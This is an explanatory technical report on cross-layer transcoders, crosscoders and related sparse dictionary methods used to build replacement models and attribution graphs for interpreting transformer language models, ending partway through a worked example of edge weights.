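# Cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders as replacement models for language models

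## What is a replacement model, and why build one from sparse features?

A replacement model is a copy of a neural network in which researchers have swapped some of the parts for substitutes that behave almost the same and are easier to read. Here the networks are transformers, the design behind most current language models, and the swapped parts are their MLP layers. A language model turns a prompt into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developers can inspect every number it computes on the way, but they aren't told what the numbers mean. Replacement models are meant to help with mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which internal steps led from the prompt to the answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built replacement models for a small 18-layer transformer and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's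 lightweight production model.

### The residual stream

A transformer converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce its output. The results of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

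Neither component overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. If r_ℓ is the vector at some position after layer ℓ, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP, then

r_ℓ = r_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

This vector is the residual stream, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) defines as a running sum of the outputs of all components so far. The sum starts with the token's initial embedding, and each layer adds to it. Layer 20 can therefore read something that layer 3 wrote even if the sixteen layers in between did nothing with it, and researchers can split a component's input into contributions from earlier components.

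Rescaling and attention complicate this. Transformers rescale the vector before passing it to each component, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for a fixed input, this step is close to multiplication by a constant. The positions that attention copies from also vary with the prompt, but once they are held fixed, attention is linear and acts on each term of a sum separately. The MLP is the main obstacle, and the reason for interest in replacing it, because its nonlinear function mixes the contributions in a way that nobody can neatly undo.

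### Why not just read the neurons?

The MLP's own neurons are the obvious units for an explanation, but a diagram built from them is hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. The concepts interfere slightly with one another, but this works as long as few are present at once.

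Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, not an established fact. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others, in which polysemantic neurons arose even when there were enough neurons for every feature. A small controlled experiment does show that compressing features into fewer neurons can produce polysemantic ones. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP fire on any token. The neurons became fairly easy to describe. On an automated test where guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.866, against 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. The team then trained a dense MLP to copy the sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. How much of the polysemanticity in large models comes from compression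 is still an open question.

There is also a case for using the model's original neurons instead of learned features. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, so this task takes about as many neurons as learned features. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as the neurons, and circuits in that basis were about a hundred times larger. Using the original neurons also introduces no approximation error.

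A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, though. When Ameisen and colleagues compared their learned features with the model's own neurons, keeping only activations above a threshold, the features did substantially better on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability scores. The best argument for learned features is probably that they are easier to label and fewer of them are active at a time. This argument doesn't require neurons to be uninterpretable.

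### Sparse autoencoders and L0

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for finding such features. It takes the activation vector h at one site in the model and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where σ is a nonlinear function that sets many entries to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The matching row of W_enc, the feature's encoder vector, determines how strongly the feature fires, and the matching column of W_dec, its decoder vector, is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction ĥ. The dictionary has many more features than h has dimensions. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping most of z at zero, in the hope that each feature will then settle on a single concept.

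L0, the average number of features active per token, measures that sparsity. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and an L0 of 235, so fewer than one feature in 100,000 was active on a typical token. Training cannot minimise L0 directly, because a count gives no useful gradient. Designers either penalise a smooth substitute, such as the sum of the activations, or keep only the k largest activations.

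L0, the number of active features, matters in every comparison between dictionaries. A dictionary with more active features can reconstruct its target better, but the explanation is longer and usually harder to understand. A low error at an L0 of 500 may therefore be less impressive than a somewhat higher error at an L0 of 50.

### Reconstructing a representation, imitating a computation

An SAE can describe an MLP's output, but it cannot replace the MLP, because its encoder needs that output as input. Even a perfect reconstruction would not show how the MLP computed the output.

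Training a second SAE on the MLP's input does not solve this problem. Suppose a feature before the MLP fires on Polish surnames and, on some prompt, helps activate a feature after the MLP. That influence passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a researcher can measure it on that prompt but cannot tell from the measurement whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always do. This example comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), which gave the first thorough study of an alternative that two earlier groups had proposed but not explored.

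Their alternative is the transcoder, now often called a per-layer transcoder (PLT) to distinguish it from the cross-layer kind. It has the same form as an SAE and differs in what it reads and what it aims at:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec, with ŷ ≈ MLP(x)

Here x is the MLP's input and the target is the MLP's output, so a trained transcoder can replace the MLP. This removes the neurons between one feature and the next. Unlike the pair of SAEs, the transcoder provides a weight between an earlier feature and a later one that is the same for every prompt. The earlier feature's direct influence on the later one at the same token is this weight multiplied by the earlier feature's activation on the prompt.

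The evidence suggests that transcoder features are at least as interpretable as SAE features, even though imitation is a different and arguably harder task than copying. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, which is effectively a tie in a sample of this size. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, used automated scoring and found a clearer advantage for transcoders. In one setting on Pythia-160M, a judge model given only a written description of a feature correctly identified which texts activated it 78.7% of the time for transcoders and 70.2% for SAEs. But splicing the plain transcoder into the model raised the prediction loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10%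 for the SAE. The transcoder reached a lower loss than the SAE only after the team added a direct linear path from input to output, creating what they call a skip transcoder.

Korznikov and colleagues could test whether the features are the right ones, which neither of those studies could do, because the true units in their sparse model are known to be the neurons. They compared how well an SAE and a transcoder of identical size and sparsity recovered the vectors that those neurons write. The transcoder's closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true vectors (1 would be perfect alignment), and the SAE's had 0.465. This is the most direct evidence that imitating a computation gets closer to its parts than reconstructing its result does. However, the test favoured the transcoder, because the sparse MLP has nearly the same mathematical form and so an almost exact solution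 existed. That isn't guaranteed for an ordinary dense MLP.

Per-layer transcoders are still in regular use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, traces circuits in the Qwen-3 models with transcoders of 163,840 features each.

### What an attribution graph is for

With a transcoder in place of every MLP, researchers can trace which features led to a particular output by building an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs, and error nodes that represent what the features failed to reproduce. Each edge measures how much one node contributes to another.

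In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have used a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training data. Both methods produce the same output, so the output alone can't show which one the model used. The paper's attribution graph contained a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both methods.

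A graph of this kind describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The original model's answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step is real. Arora and colleagues later found comparable steps in Llama 3.1 8B using plain neurons, so the finding does not depend on one kind of dictionary.

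The researchers also chose this example from their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph covers only one prompt, and a joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations describes graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. For example, a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without directly showing how it adds numbers in general.

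### Three yardsticks

How good is a replacement model? Three different measurements go by names that are easy to confuse.

Reconstruction error is the share of the target's variance that the features do not reproduce. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1. The target depends on the method. An SAE reconstructs the activations it takes as input, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output without receiving that output as input. A 10% error for both therefore does not mean that they have captured equal amounts of the model.

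Sufficiency is how fully the features account for the model's output. The strictest test is to replace all the MLPs at once and check whether the most likely next token stays the same. Small errors can then accumulate, because each layer works on a residual stream that earlier substitutes have already distorted. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, but the replacement model chose the same token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so the test was harder than one on ordinary text. A less strict test measures how much of the influence on the output comes from features and how much from error nodes.

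Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model gets its results by the same steps as the original. Matching outputs cannot establish this. When studying a single prompt, researchers add the reconstruction errors back in as constants, which makes the replacement match the original exactly, whatever its features are doing. To test faithfulness, they perturb both models in the same way and check whether the downstream effects agree.

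Addition shows why this should be measured separately. Other researchers have presented evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs for the same task show lookup-table features, each covering certain combinations of inputs. The two accounts may be compatible, but a transcoder can match an MLP's outputs on every prompt and still break up the geometry that produced them.

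"Faithfulness" is ambiguous in this literature. Dunefsky and colleagues use it for how closely a transcoder's output matches the MLP's, while Arora and colleagues use it for how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves, which is closer to sufficiency.

### Features that span layers

SAEs and per-layer transcoders each cover one layer at a time, but the residual stream carries information forward, so a concept written early is still there many layers later. Paulo and colleagues note that SAEs on neighbouring layers of the stream learn very similar features. Listing the same concept again at each layer makes a graph longer than it needs to be. The natural fix is to let one feature cover several layers, which can be done in two ways. A crosscoder extends the SAE with features that jointly reconstruct the activations at many layers. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the transcoder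 with features that each read the stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

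## What exactly does each method compute?

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced both crosscoders and CLTs in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, an Anthropic research note that they asked readers to treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

### The crosscoder

Let h_ℓ be a model's activation vector at layer ℓ for one token, most often the residual stream. The crosscoder computes

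z = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc^ℓ h_ℓ + b_enc)

ĥ_ℓ = W_dec^ℓ z + b_dec^ℓ

The crosscoder multiplies each layer's activations by that layer's encoder matrix, adds up the results, and applies a ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero. This gives a single list of feature activations z for the token, which all the layers share. Each layer's decoder matrix maps z to a reconstruction of that layer's activations. In an 18-layer model, one feature therefore has 18 encoder vectors, 18 decoder vectors and one activation per token.

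Summing across layers before the ReLU helps if the model spreads one feature over several layers. Lindsey and colleagues point out that two neighbouring layers both add to the same residual stream, so they can work almost like parallel halves of one larger layer, and the model may put part of a feature in each. They call this cross-layer superposition. A dictionary trained on one layer's output would receive only part of the signal, whereas a crosscoder can combine the parts.

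Separate decoders allow a feature to point in different directions at different layers. It counts as one feature because it fires on the same tokens. Earlier work by Yun and others fitted one dictionary to all layers, which treats a feature as the same only if its direction stays the same. That assumption looks too strict, because in the 18-layer model that Lindsey and colleagues studied, most features' directions were more stable across layers than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, even over layers where the feature remained strong.

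The sites don't have to be the residual stream. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses 17 sites before and after the attention and MLP layers of a small story-writing model. The sites can also belong to two models, so that the features show what the models share and what only one of them has. However, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be harder to interpret.

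Training minimises

Loss = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ − ĥ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i (Σ_ℓ ‖d_i^ℓ‖)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over layers. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations so that the layers would contribute comparably. The second term is the sparsity penalty, where d_i^ℓ is feature i's decoder vector at layer ℓ, ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction error. Without the decoder lengths, training could reduce the penalty without making the features any sparser, because halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector would halve the sum of the activations and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

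### The price of writing to many layers

The penalty sums the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, which gives the L1 norm of those lengths. An alternative is to concatenate the vectors and use the length of the result, √(Σ_ℓ ‖d_i^ℓ‖²), which is the L2 norm of the same lengths.

Suppose four features always fire together with the same activation, and each has one decoder vector of length 1, at a different layer. Their combined penalty is 4 per unit of activation under either version. If a single feature with all four decoder vectors replaces them, the L1 penalty is still 4, but the L2 penalty falls to √4 = 2, so the L2 version favors merging.

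The two versions also penalize weak decoders differently. If a feature has a single decoder vector of length 1, adding another of length 0.1 at a new layer raises the L1 penalty by 10% but the L2 penalty by only 0.5%. The L1 version therefore pushes a feature's weak decoders towards zero, while the L2 version adds very little penalty when a feature writes a small amount to every layer.

Lindsey and colleagues used the L1 version in all their experiments. Merging features from several layers into one does not lower the L1 penalty, so the crosscoder's loss is comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs, and the features that belong to only some layers stand out. The L2 version gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active features across the model, because it comes closer to counting a feature once however many layers it writes to, while the L1 version in effect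 counts it once per layer. They suggest the L2 version for anyone who needs neither layer-specific features nor a comparison with SAEs.

Decoder lengths may be a poor guide to how many layers a feature involves, and to which layers matter. *fmxcoders* (2026) introduced a measure of functional dependence and found that features in standard crosscoders depend on about two layers on average, even though their weight norms are spread evenly over the layers. It proposes tying the layers' weights together through a shared low-rank structure and hiding random layers during training. Across four models, from GPT2-Small to Gemma2-2B, this roughly doubled the average coherence score and cut the squared error by 25–50%. Lindsey and colleagues had seen a somewhat different pattern in their model, where most features' decoder lengths peaked at one layer and fell away on both sides, often gradually.

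### The cross-layer transcoder

In a CLT, every feature belongs to one layer. Let x_ℓ be the residual stream that the MLP at layer ℓ reads, and m_ℓ that MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues compute

z_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x_ℓ)

m̂_ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) W_dec^(k→ℓ) z_k

The encoder at layer ℓ takes only x_ℓ as input. The matrix W_dec^(k→ℓ) maps the feature activations at layer k to their contribution to the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ. The prediction for layer 5 is thus the sum of five contributions, one from the features at each of layers 1 through 5. Setting every decoder matrix to zero except those with k = ℓ would leave a stack of per-layer transcoders (PLTs), so a CLT can compute anything that PLTs with the same number of features at each layer can.

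JumpReLU is a ReLU with a threshold. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which sets out a training recipe for SAEs and crosscoders, defines it as

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

with a separate learned threshold θ for each feature. An ordinary ReLU can also suppress weak activations if its bias is negative, but the bias then reduces the strong ones too. With a bias of −2, an input of 5 becomes 3. With a JumpReLU threshold of 2, it stays at 5. The drawback is that a jump has no useful gradient, so the training code substitutes an artificial one for inputs near the threshold.

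The CLT's loss is

Loss = Σ_ℓ ‖m_ℓ − m̂_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖D_(ℓ,i)‖ · z_(ℓ,i))

where D_(ℓ,i) is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature i at layer ℓ. Barez and colleagues write its length out as the square root of the summed squares of the individual lengths. This is the L2 norm that Lindsey and colleagues had chosen not to use for their crosscoders, now inside a tanh.

The tanh function rises steeply from 0 and then flattens out at 1, so the penalty comes close to a count of active features. The constant c sets how soon it flattens. With c = 4, as in Anthropic's recipe, the penalty on a feature is 0.38 if its activation times its decoder length is 0.1, 0.96 if the product is 0.5, and almost exactly 1 if the product is 5. A plain L1 penalty would be fifty times as large for the last feature as for the first, so training would tend to shrink strong activations below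 their correct values. The recipe also adds a small penalty on features that do not fire, which helps prevent "dead" features that are never active.

Together, the L2 norm and the tanh mean that writing to many layers adds very little to a CLT feature's penalty. Suppose a feature has an activation of 0.5 and one decoder vector of length 1, and training then gives it three more of the same length at later layers. The length of the concatenated vector rises from 1 to 2, and the penalty rises from 0.96 to just under 1. The crosscoder's L1 penalty would have quadrupled. The CLT's weak penalty on writing to more layers is relevant to whether it skips steps that the model takes.

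A CLT is not defined by its activation function or its penalty. Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU with a tanh penalty did modestly better than the alternatives they tried, but suspect that other combinations could do about as well. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 3 models, keeps JumpReLU but replaces the tanh penalty with one on L0 itself. This penalty grows with the square of the distance between L0 and a chosen target, and training again uses artificial gradients. Because L0 only counts active features, a feature's contribution to it is the same whether the feature writes to one layer or to twenty.

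Some CLTs also have a linear path from each MLP's input to the same MLP's output, as in the skip transcoders of Paulo and colleagues. The features then only have to reconstruct the part of that output that the linear path doesn't capture.

### Which layers a feature can read

In the crosscoder's equations, every feature reads every layer, while a CLT feature reads only one. Lindsey and colleagues treat this difference as a question of causality and distinguish three variants.

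| Variant | What a feature reads | What it reconstructs | What can run forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal crosscoder | All the chosen layers | The same layers | Nothing, because no feature has a value until the model has computed the last layer |
| Weakly causal crosscoder (WCC) | One layer | That layer and later ones | A layer's features, once the original model has computed that layer |
| Strictly causal crosscoder, such as a CLT | The residual stream at one layer | Only what the model computes after that point; for a CLT, the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones | The features in place of the MLPs, alongside the model's own attention |

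In an acausal crosscoder, the reconstruction of layer 3 can depend on activations from layer 15. This is acceptable for cataloguing the model's concepts, but it makes little sense in a causal explanation, because the model computes layer 3 before layer 15.

A crosscoder's reconstructions of successive layers also need not follow from one another. Passing its reconstruction of layer 4 through the model's real layer 5 may give a different result from its reconstruction of layer 5, and the loss does not penalise the difference. *Interactions between crosscoder features* treats this difference as an error term in a proof about the model's performance. With current crosscoders, the errors are too large for the proof to give a meaningful bound on a full model. A crosscoder can therefore describe every layer fairly well without explaining most of how the model computes each layer from the previous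 one.

A WCC removes the dependence on later layers, but it still needs the original model. Suppose a concept first appears at layer 5. Features from layers 1 to 4 can predict whatever part of layer 5 follows from them in a fixed way. If the concept depends on a combination that none of them captures, it needs its own feature at layer 5, and the original model must produce its layer 5 activations before that feature can be computed.

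The encoder therefore plays a different role in the two designs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a transcoder's encoders as weights of a replacement model, because they determine how earlier features activate later ones. It treats an SAE's encoders only as a tool for inferring which features are active, and omits them from graphs built from SAEs. The same reasoning applies to a WCC, whose encoders also read activations that their own features help to reconstruct.

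A CLT satisfies the strict condition even though its features read layer ℓ and write to layer ℓ. They read the stream before the MLP and predict what the MLP then adds to it. The strict condition has a cost, however. Lindsey and colleagues noted that strictly causal crosscoders of this kind cannot capture what attention does, since they work on one token position at a time. They considered three ways around this:

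- treat attention as linear, given the attention pattern that the model actually used on the prompt;
- add weakly causal crosscoders for the attention outputs;
- develop interpretable replacements for the attention layers.

Ameisen and colleagues took the first route for their attribution graphs.

Besides causality, crosscoders can differ in which layers they cover. Lindsey and colleagues also tried limiting each feature to a window of K neighbouring layers, ranging from one layer, which gives separate SAEs, to all the layers, which gives the full acausal crosscoder. The loss changed roughly in proportion to K, so no intermediate width offered a clearly better trade-off. A crosscoder can also skip layers. The WCCs in Gemma Scope 2 each cover four layers, spaced from 25% to 85% of the way through the model.

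### One family, later two names

The 2024 note presents SAEs and transcoders as special cases of crosscoders, and the term "cross-layer transcoder" first appears there as the name of a strictly causal crosscoder. By that definition, this report compares CLTs with other crosscoders. Ameisen and colleagues still used "crosscoder" in this broad sense in March 2025, when they compared their CLT-based method with earlier transcoder work and wrote that they "use crosscoders to absorb redundant features".

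Later work treats crosscoders and CLTs as separate methods. McDougall and colleagues list weakly causal crosscoders (WCCs) and CLTs as two types of multi-layer model, and describe crosscoders as a generalisation of SAEs and CLTs as a generalisation of transcoders. The model card for one of their releases, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists one folder for crosscoders, trained on four layers of the residual stream, and another for CLTs, trained to predict the MLP outputs. Barez and colleagues also give the two methods separate sections and equations. Researchers at Anthropic now commonly use the abbreviation "WCC", as in an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread that uses features from a 10-million-feature WCC to explain attention heads.

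Papers use the term "crosscoder" inconsistently. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes "causal crosscoders" as a generalisation of transcoders that predict later layers from earlier ones, while the causal crosscoders of Barez and colleagues read only from layers up to the current one. The latter description also fits a WCC. Readers therefore need to check what a given crosscoder's features read and what they reconstruct. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing the methods because it separates dictionaries that describe activations from those that can replace MLPs.

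### Reconstructing both sides of one MLP

One design from the 2024 note sits between the two. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on two sites, the residual stream before an MLP and the output that the MLP writes back. The encoders read only the first site, as in a transcoder. The decoders reconstruct both. With x for the stream and m for the MLP's output, the equations are

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_pre z + b_pre, m̂ = W_post z + b_post

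A plain transcoder would reconstruct only m. The extra decoder, which produces x̂, makes it possible to tell whether the MLP created a feature or merely passed it on. Lindsey and colleagues compared the lengths of each feature's decoder vectors before and after the MLP and found three clear groups. Some features had weight only before the MLP, so they were present in its input but not in its output. Others had weight in both. The rest had weight only in the output, and they interpret these as newly computed.

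The penalty may partly explain why the three groups separate so cleanly. These experiments used the L1 version, which pushes weak decoders towards zero and so favours features that are wholly on one side. It would be useful to know whether the three groups also appear with the L2 version.

Because the encoders read only the MLP's input, a researcher can also calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a new one. The contribution is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its pre-MLP decoder vector and the new feature's encoder vector. One new feature fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were features that each fired on one such word in certain contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often found features for specific instances feeding a feature for a more abstract concept, but they describe the evidence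 as anecdotal.

They also looked at features with between 30% and 70% of their decoder weight in the MLP's output. If the MLP were only amplifying these features, the two decoder vectors would point the same way. The vectors were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly low and varied widely. MLPs seem to relay many features along a new direction without otherwise changing them, which could explain why crosscoder features drift from layer to layer.

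### A three-layer example

Consider a model with three layers. Let r_1, r_2 and r_3 be the residual stream after each layer, x_1 the stream just before the first MLP, and m_1, m_2 and m_3 the MLP outputs. A feature of layer 1 has three decoder vectors under each method. (Acausal features don't belong to a layer, so for that row take one that first appears in layer 1.)

| Method | Encoder reads | First decoder helps match | Second decoder helps match | Third decoder helps match |
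|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal crosscoder | r_1, r_2 and r_3 | r_1 | r_2 | r_3 |
| WCC | r_1 | r_1 | r_2 | r_3 |
| CLT | x_1 | m_1 | m_2 | m_3 |

The active features jointly approximate each target, so no single decoder vector has to match it alone. A CLT predicts m_2 by summing what the active layer-1 and layer-2 features write there. A WCC reconstructs r_2 from the active features of layers 1 and 2 in the same way. In an acausal crosscoder, every active feature contributes to the reconstruction of every layer.

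Suppose the first MLP writes a vector v, meaning "Texas", whenever the token is "Dallas", and attention plays no part. The ideal decoder vectors depend on what the later MLPs do with v.

| Behaviour of the later MLPs | Crosscoder's decoders (either kind) | CLT's decoders |
|---|---|---|
| They leave v alone | v, v, v | v, 0, 0 |
| The second MLP adds another half of v | v, 1.5v, 1.5v | v, 0.5v, 0 |
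| The second MLP removes v | v, 0, 0 | v, −v, 0 |

The crosscoder's decoders represent how much of v is in the stream at each layer, while the CLT's represent how much each MLP added. In this example, each CLT decoder after the first is the difference between two successive crosscoder decoders. If the later MLPs don't change the amount of v, the crosscoder has to reproduce it three times and the CLT only once. A concept that persists for many layers therefore counts much more toward a crosscoder's reconstruction error than toward a CLT's.

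The encoders also detect different things. The WCC encoder reads r_1, which already contains v, so it only has to detect v. The CLT encoder reads x_1, which does not yet contain v, so it has to detect "Dallas", the condition that makes the first MLP write v. The CLT feature therefore has to compute v from "Dallas", as the MLP does.

In the second case, the equations don't determine which CLT feature writes 0.5v to the second MLP's output. The layer-1 feature can write it directly, or a layer-2 feature can read v from the residual stream and write it, as the model does. Both solutions reproduce m_1 and m_2 exactly, but the sparsity penalty favours the first because it needs one active feature instead of two.

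## How does a cross-layer transcoder stand in for the model's MLP layers?

During training, a CLT predicts the MLP outputs while the original model keeps running on the real ones. A replacement model runs on the predictions instead. Ameisen and colleagues build two versions. The full replacement model works on any prompt but often gives a different answer from the original. The local replacement model is built for a single prompt, on which it matches the original exactly, and attribution graphs describe this version.

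### The full replacement model

The full replacement model processes a prompt in the same order as the original. When the residual stream reaches the MLP of layer ℓ, the CLT's encoder for that layer computes which features are active. The model then replaces the MLP's output with the CLT's prediction m̂_ℓ, the sum of what the active features of layers 1 to ℓ write to that layer, so the original MLP neurons have no effect. Attention and normalisation run as usual, and each attention head still computes which positions to copy from.

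In the full replacement, most features receive inputs unlike those in their training data. During training, every encoder read the residual stream of the original model, but now only the features of the first MLP do. Their prediction of that MLP's output is slightly wrong, so the stream that reaches layer 2 is slightly wrong too. Attention in layer 2 may then copy from somewhat different positions, and the input to the layer-2 features contains both errors. Training doesn't teach the features to correct such errors, because the errors never occur in training.

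Thresholds can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose a layer-2 feature has a threshold of 1.0 and would receive an input of 1.05 in the original stream. If earlier errors lower that input to 0.95, the feature switches off. Because a CLT feature writes to every later layer, all of those layers lose its contribution.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) found that the image model ViT-B/32 stayed close to its original performance when CLTs or PLTs replaced only its late layers, but performed worse when they replaced every layer at every token position. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of replacing what early layers do with image patches, so accumulated error may be only part of the explanation.

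*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that researchers should care about the full replacement, not just how well each MLP's output is reconstructed, because a replacement model should explain the behaviour on its own. But the best CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original's top token on only half of the test prompts. A graph of the full replacement would therefore often explain an answer that the original model didn't give.

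### The local replacement model

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model on it and store three things: the output of every MLP, the attention patterns (the weights with which each head copies from each position), and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model divides its vectors when it rescales them). They then build a model that

- uses the CLT features in place of the MLPs, as before;
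- uses the stored attention patterns and denominators instead of computing new ones;
- adds a constant error term, ε_ℓ = m_ℓ − m̂_ℓ, to the CLT's output at every layer and token position.

With the error terms added, the replacement reproduces the original model's output. Nothing before the first MLP has changed, so its features read the same stream as in the original model. Their prediction plus the error term is m̂_1 + (m_1 − m̂_1) = m_1, the true MLP output. The stream entering layer 2 is therefore also the true one, and the same reasoning applies at each later layer until the final output. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds a local replacement for a diffusion model that handles text and images, and the replacement matches the original up to floating-point rounding error.

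This match would hold for any dictionary, however bad, so it is no evidence that the features work the way the MLPs do. If every feature were inactive on the prompt and the CLT predicted zero everywhere, the error terms would equal the MLP outputs, and the local replacement would still reproduce the original exactly.

The local replacement can behave differently from the original model as soon as something changes. If researchers suppress a layer-3 feature in both, all the neurons in the original's later MLPs respond to the altered residual stream. In the local replacement, only the features respond, and the error terms keep their old values. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and departs from it further away. Barez and colleagues point out that the stored denominators have the same problem, because a large enough intervention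 would change them in the original model but not in the local replacement.

### Why the edges are linear

An edge in an attribution graph measures how much a source feature s contributes directly to a target feature t. In the original model this contribution is not well defined, because the signal from s may pass through MLP neurons and may also change the attention patterns and normalization denominators, all of which respond nonlinearly.

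The local replacement model removes these obstacles. Features replace the neurons, so if s affects t through another feature, the graph shows that feature as a node with an edge from s and an edge to t. A direct edge from s to t covers only the effect that travels through the residual stream and attention heads. Because the attention patterns and normalization denominators are held fixed, this effect is linear, so doubling the activation of s doubles its direct effect on t.

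The target's own JumpReLU is still nonlinear, so this holds for the number that goes into the JumpReLU, called the pre-activation. With the factors in the order in which the signal travels, the formula that Ameisen and colleagues use is

A_(s→t) = z_s · Σ_(ℓ=ℓ_s)^(ℓ_t−1) e_t · (J_ℓ d_s^ℓ)

where

- A_(s→t) is the weight of the edge;
- z_s is the source's activation on this prompt;
- ℓ_s and ℓ_t are the layers whose features include s and t;
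- d_s^ℓ is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ;
- e_t is the target's encoder vector;
- J_ℓ is a matrix, the Jacobian, that carries a vector from the source's token position just after the MLP of layer ℓ to the place where the target reads, with MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators held constant.

The sum stops at layer ℓ_t − 1 because the target reads the stream before its own layer's MLP writes to it. A PLT feature writes to only one layer, so for PLTs the sum has a single term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form.

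J_ℓ sums the contributions of every path the signal can take. At each layer, the signal can stay in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or go through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's attention weight and output-value (OV) matrix. The residual stream doesn't move information between token positions, so an edge between features at different positions has to go through at least one attention head.

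Edges into an output node work the same way, except that the token's unembedding vector (the vector that turns the final stream into that token's score) replaces the encoder, and the calculation uses all of the source's decoder vectors. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used this calculation on GPT-2 Small completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". One layer-8 feature directly promoted large two-digit years and suppressed those up to about 12. Its direct effect was much the same whatever the starting year, even though the texts on which it was most active suggested that it really was comparing numbers. Goodfire suggests that the calculation misses something because it looks at one feature in isolation. A direct edge leaves out a feature's effects through other features.

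### A worked edge

Suppose a layer-1 feature has an activation of 2, and a layer-4 feature reads from the residual stream. For simplicity, assume both are at the same token position, no attention head carries anything between them, and normalisation can be ignored. J_ℓ then changes nothing, and each term is the dot product of a decoder vector and the target's encoder vector.

| Layer to which the source writes | Dot product with the target's encoder | Multiplied by the activation of 2 |
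|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.6 | 1.2 |

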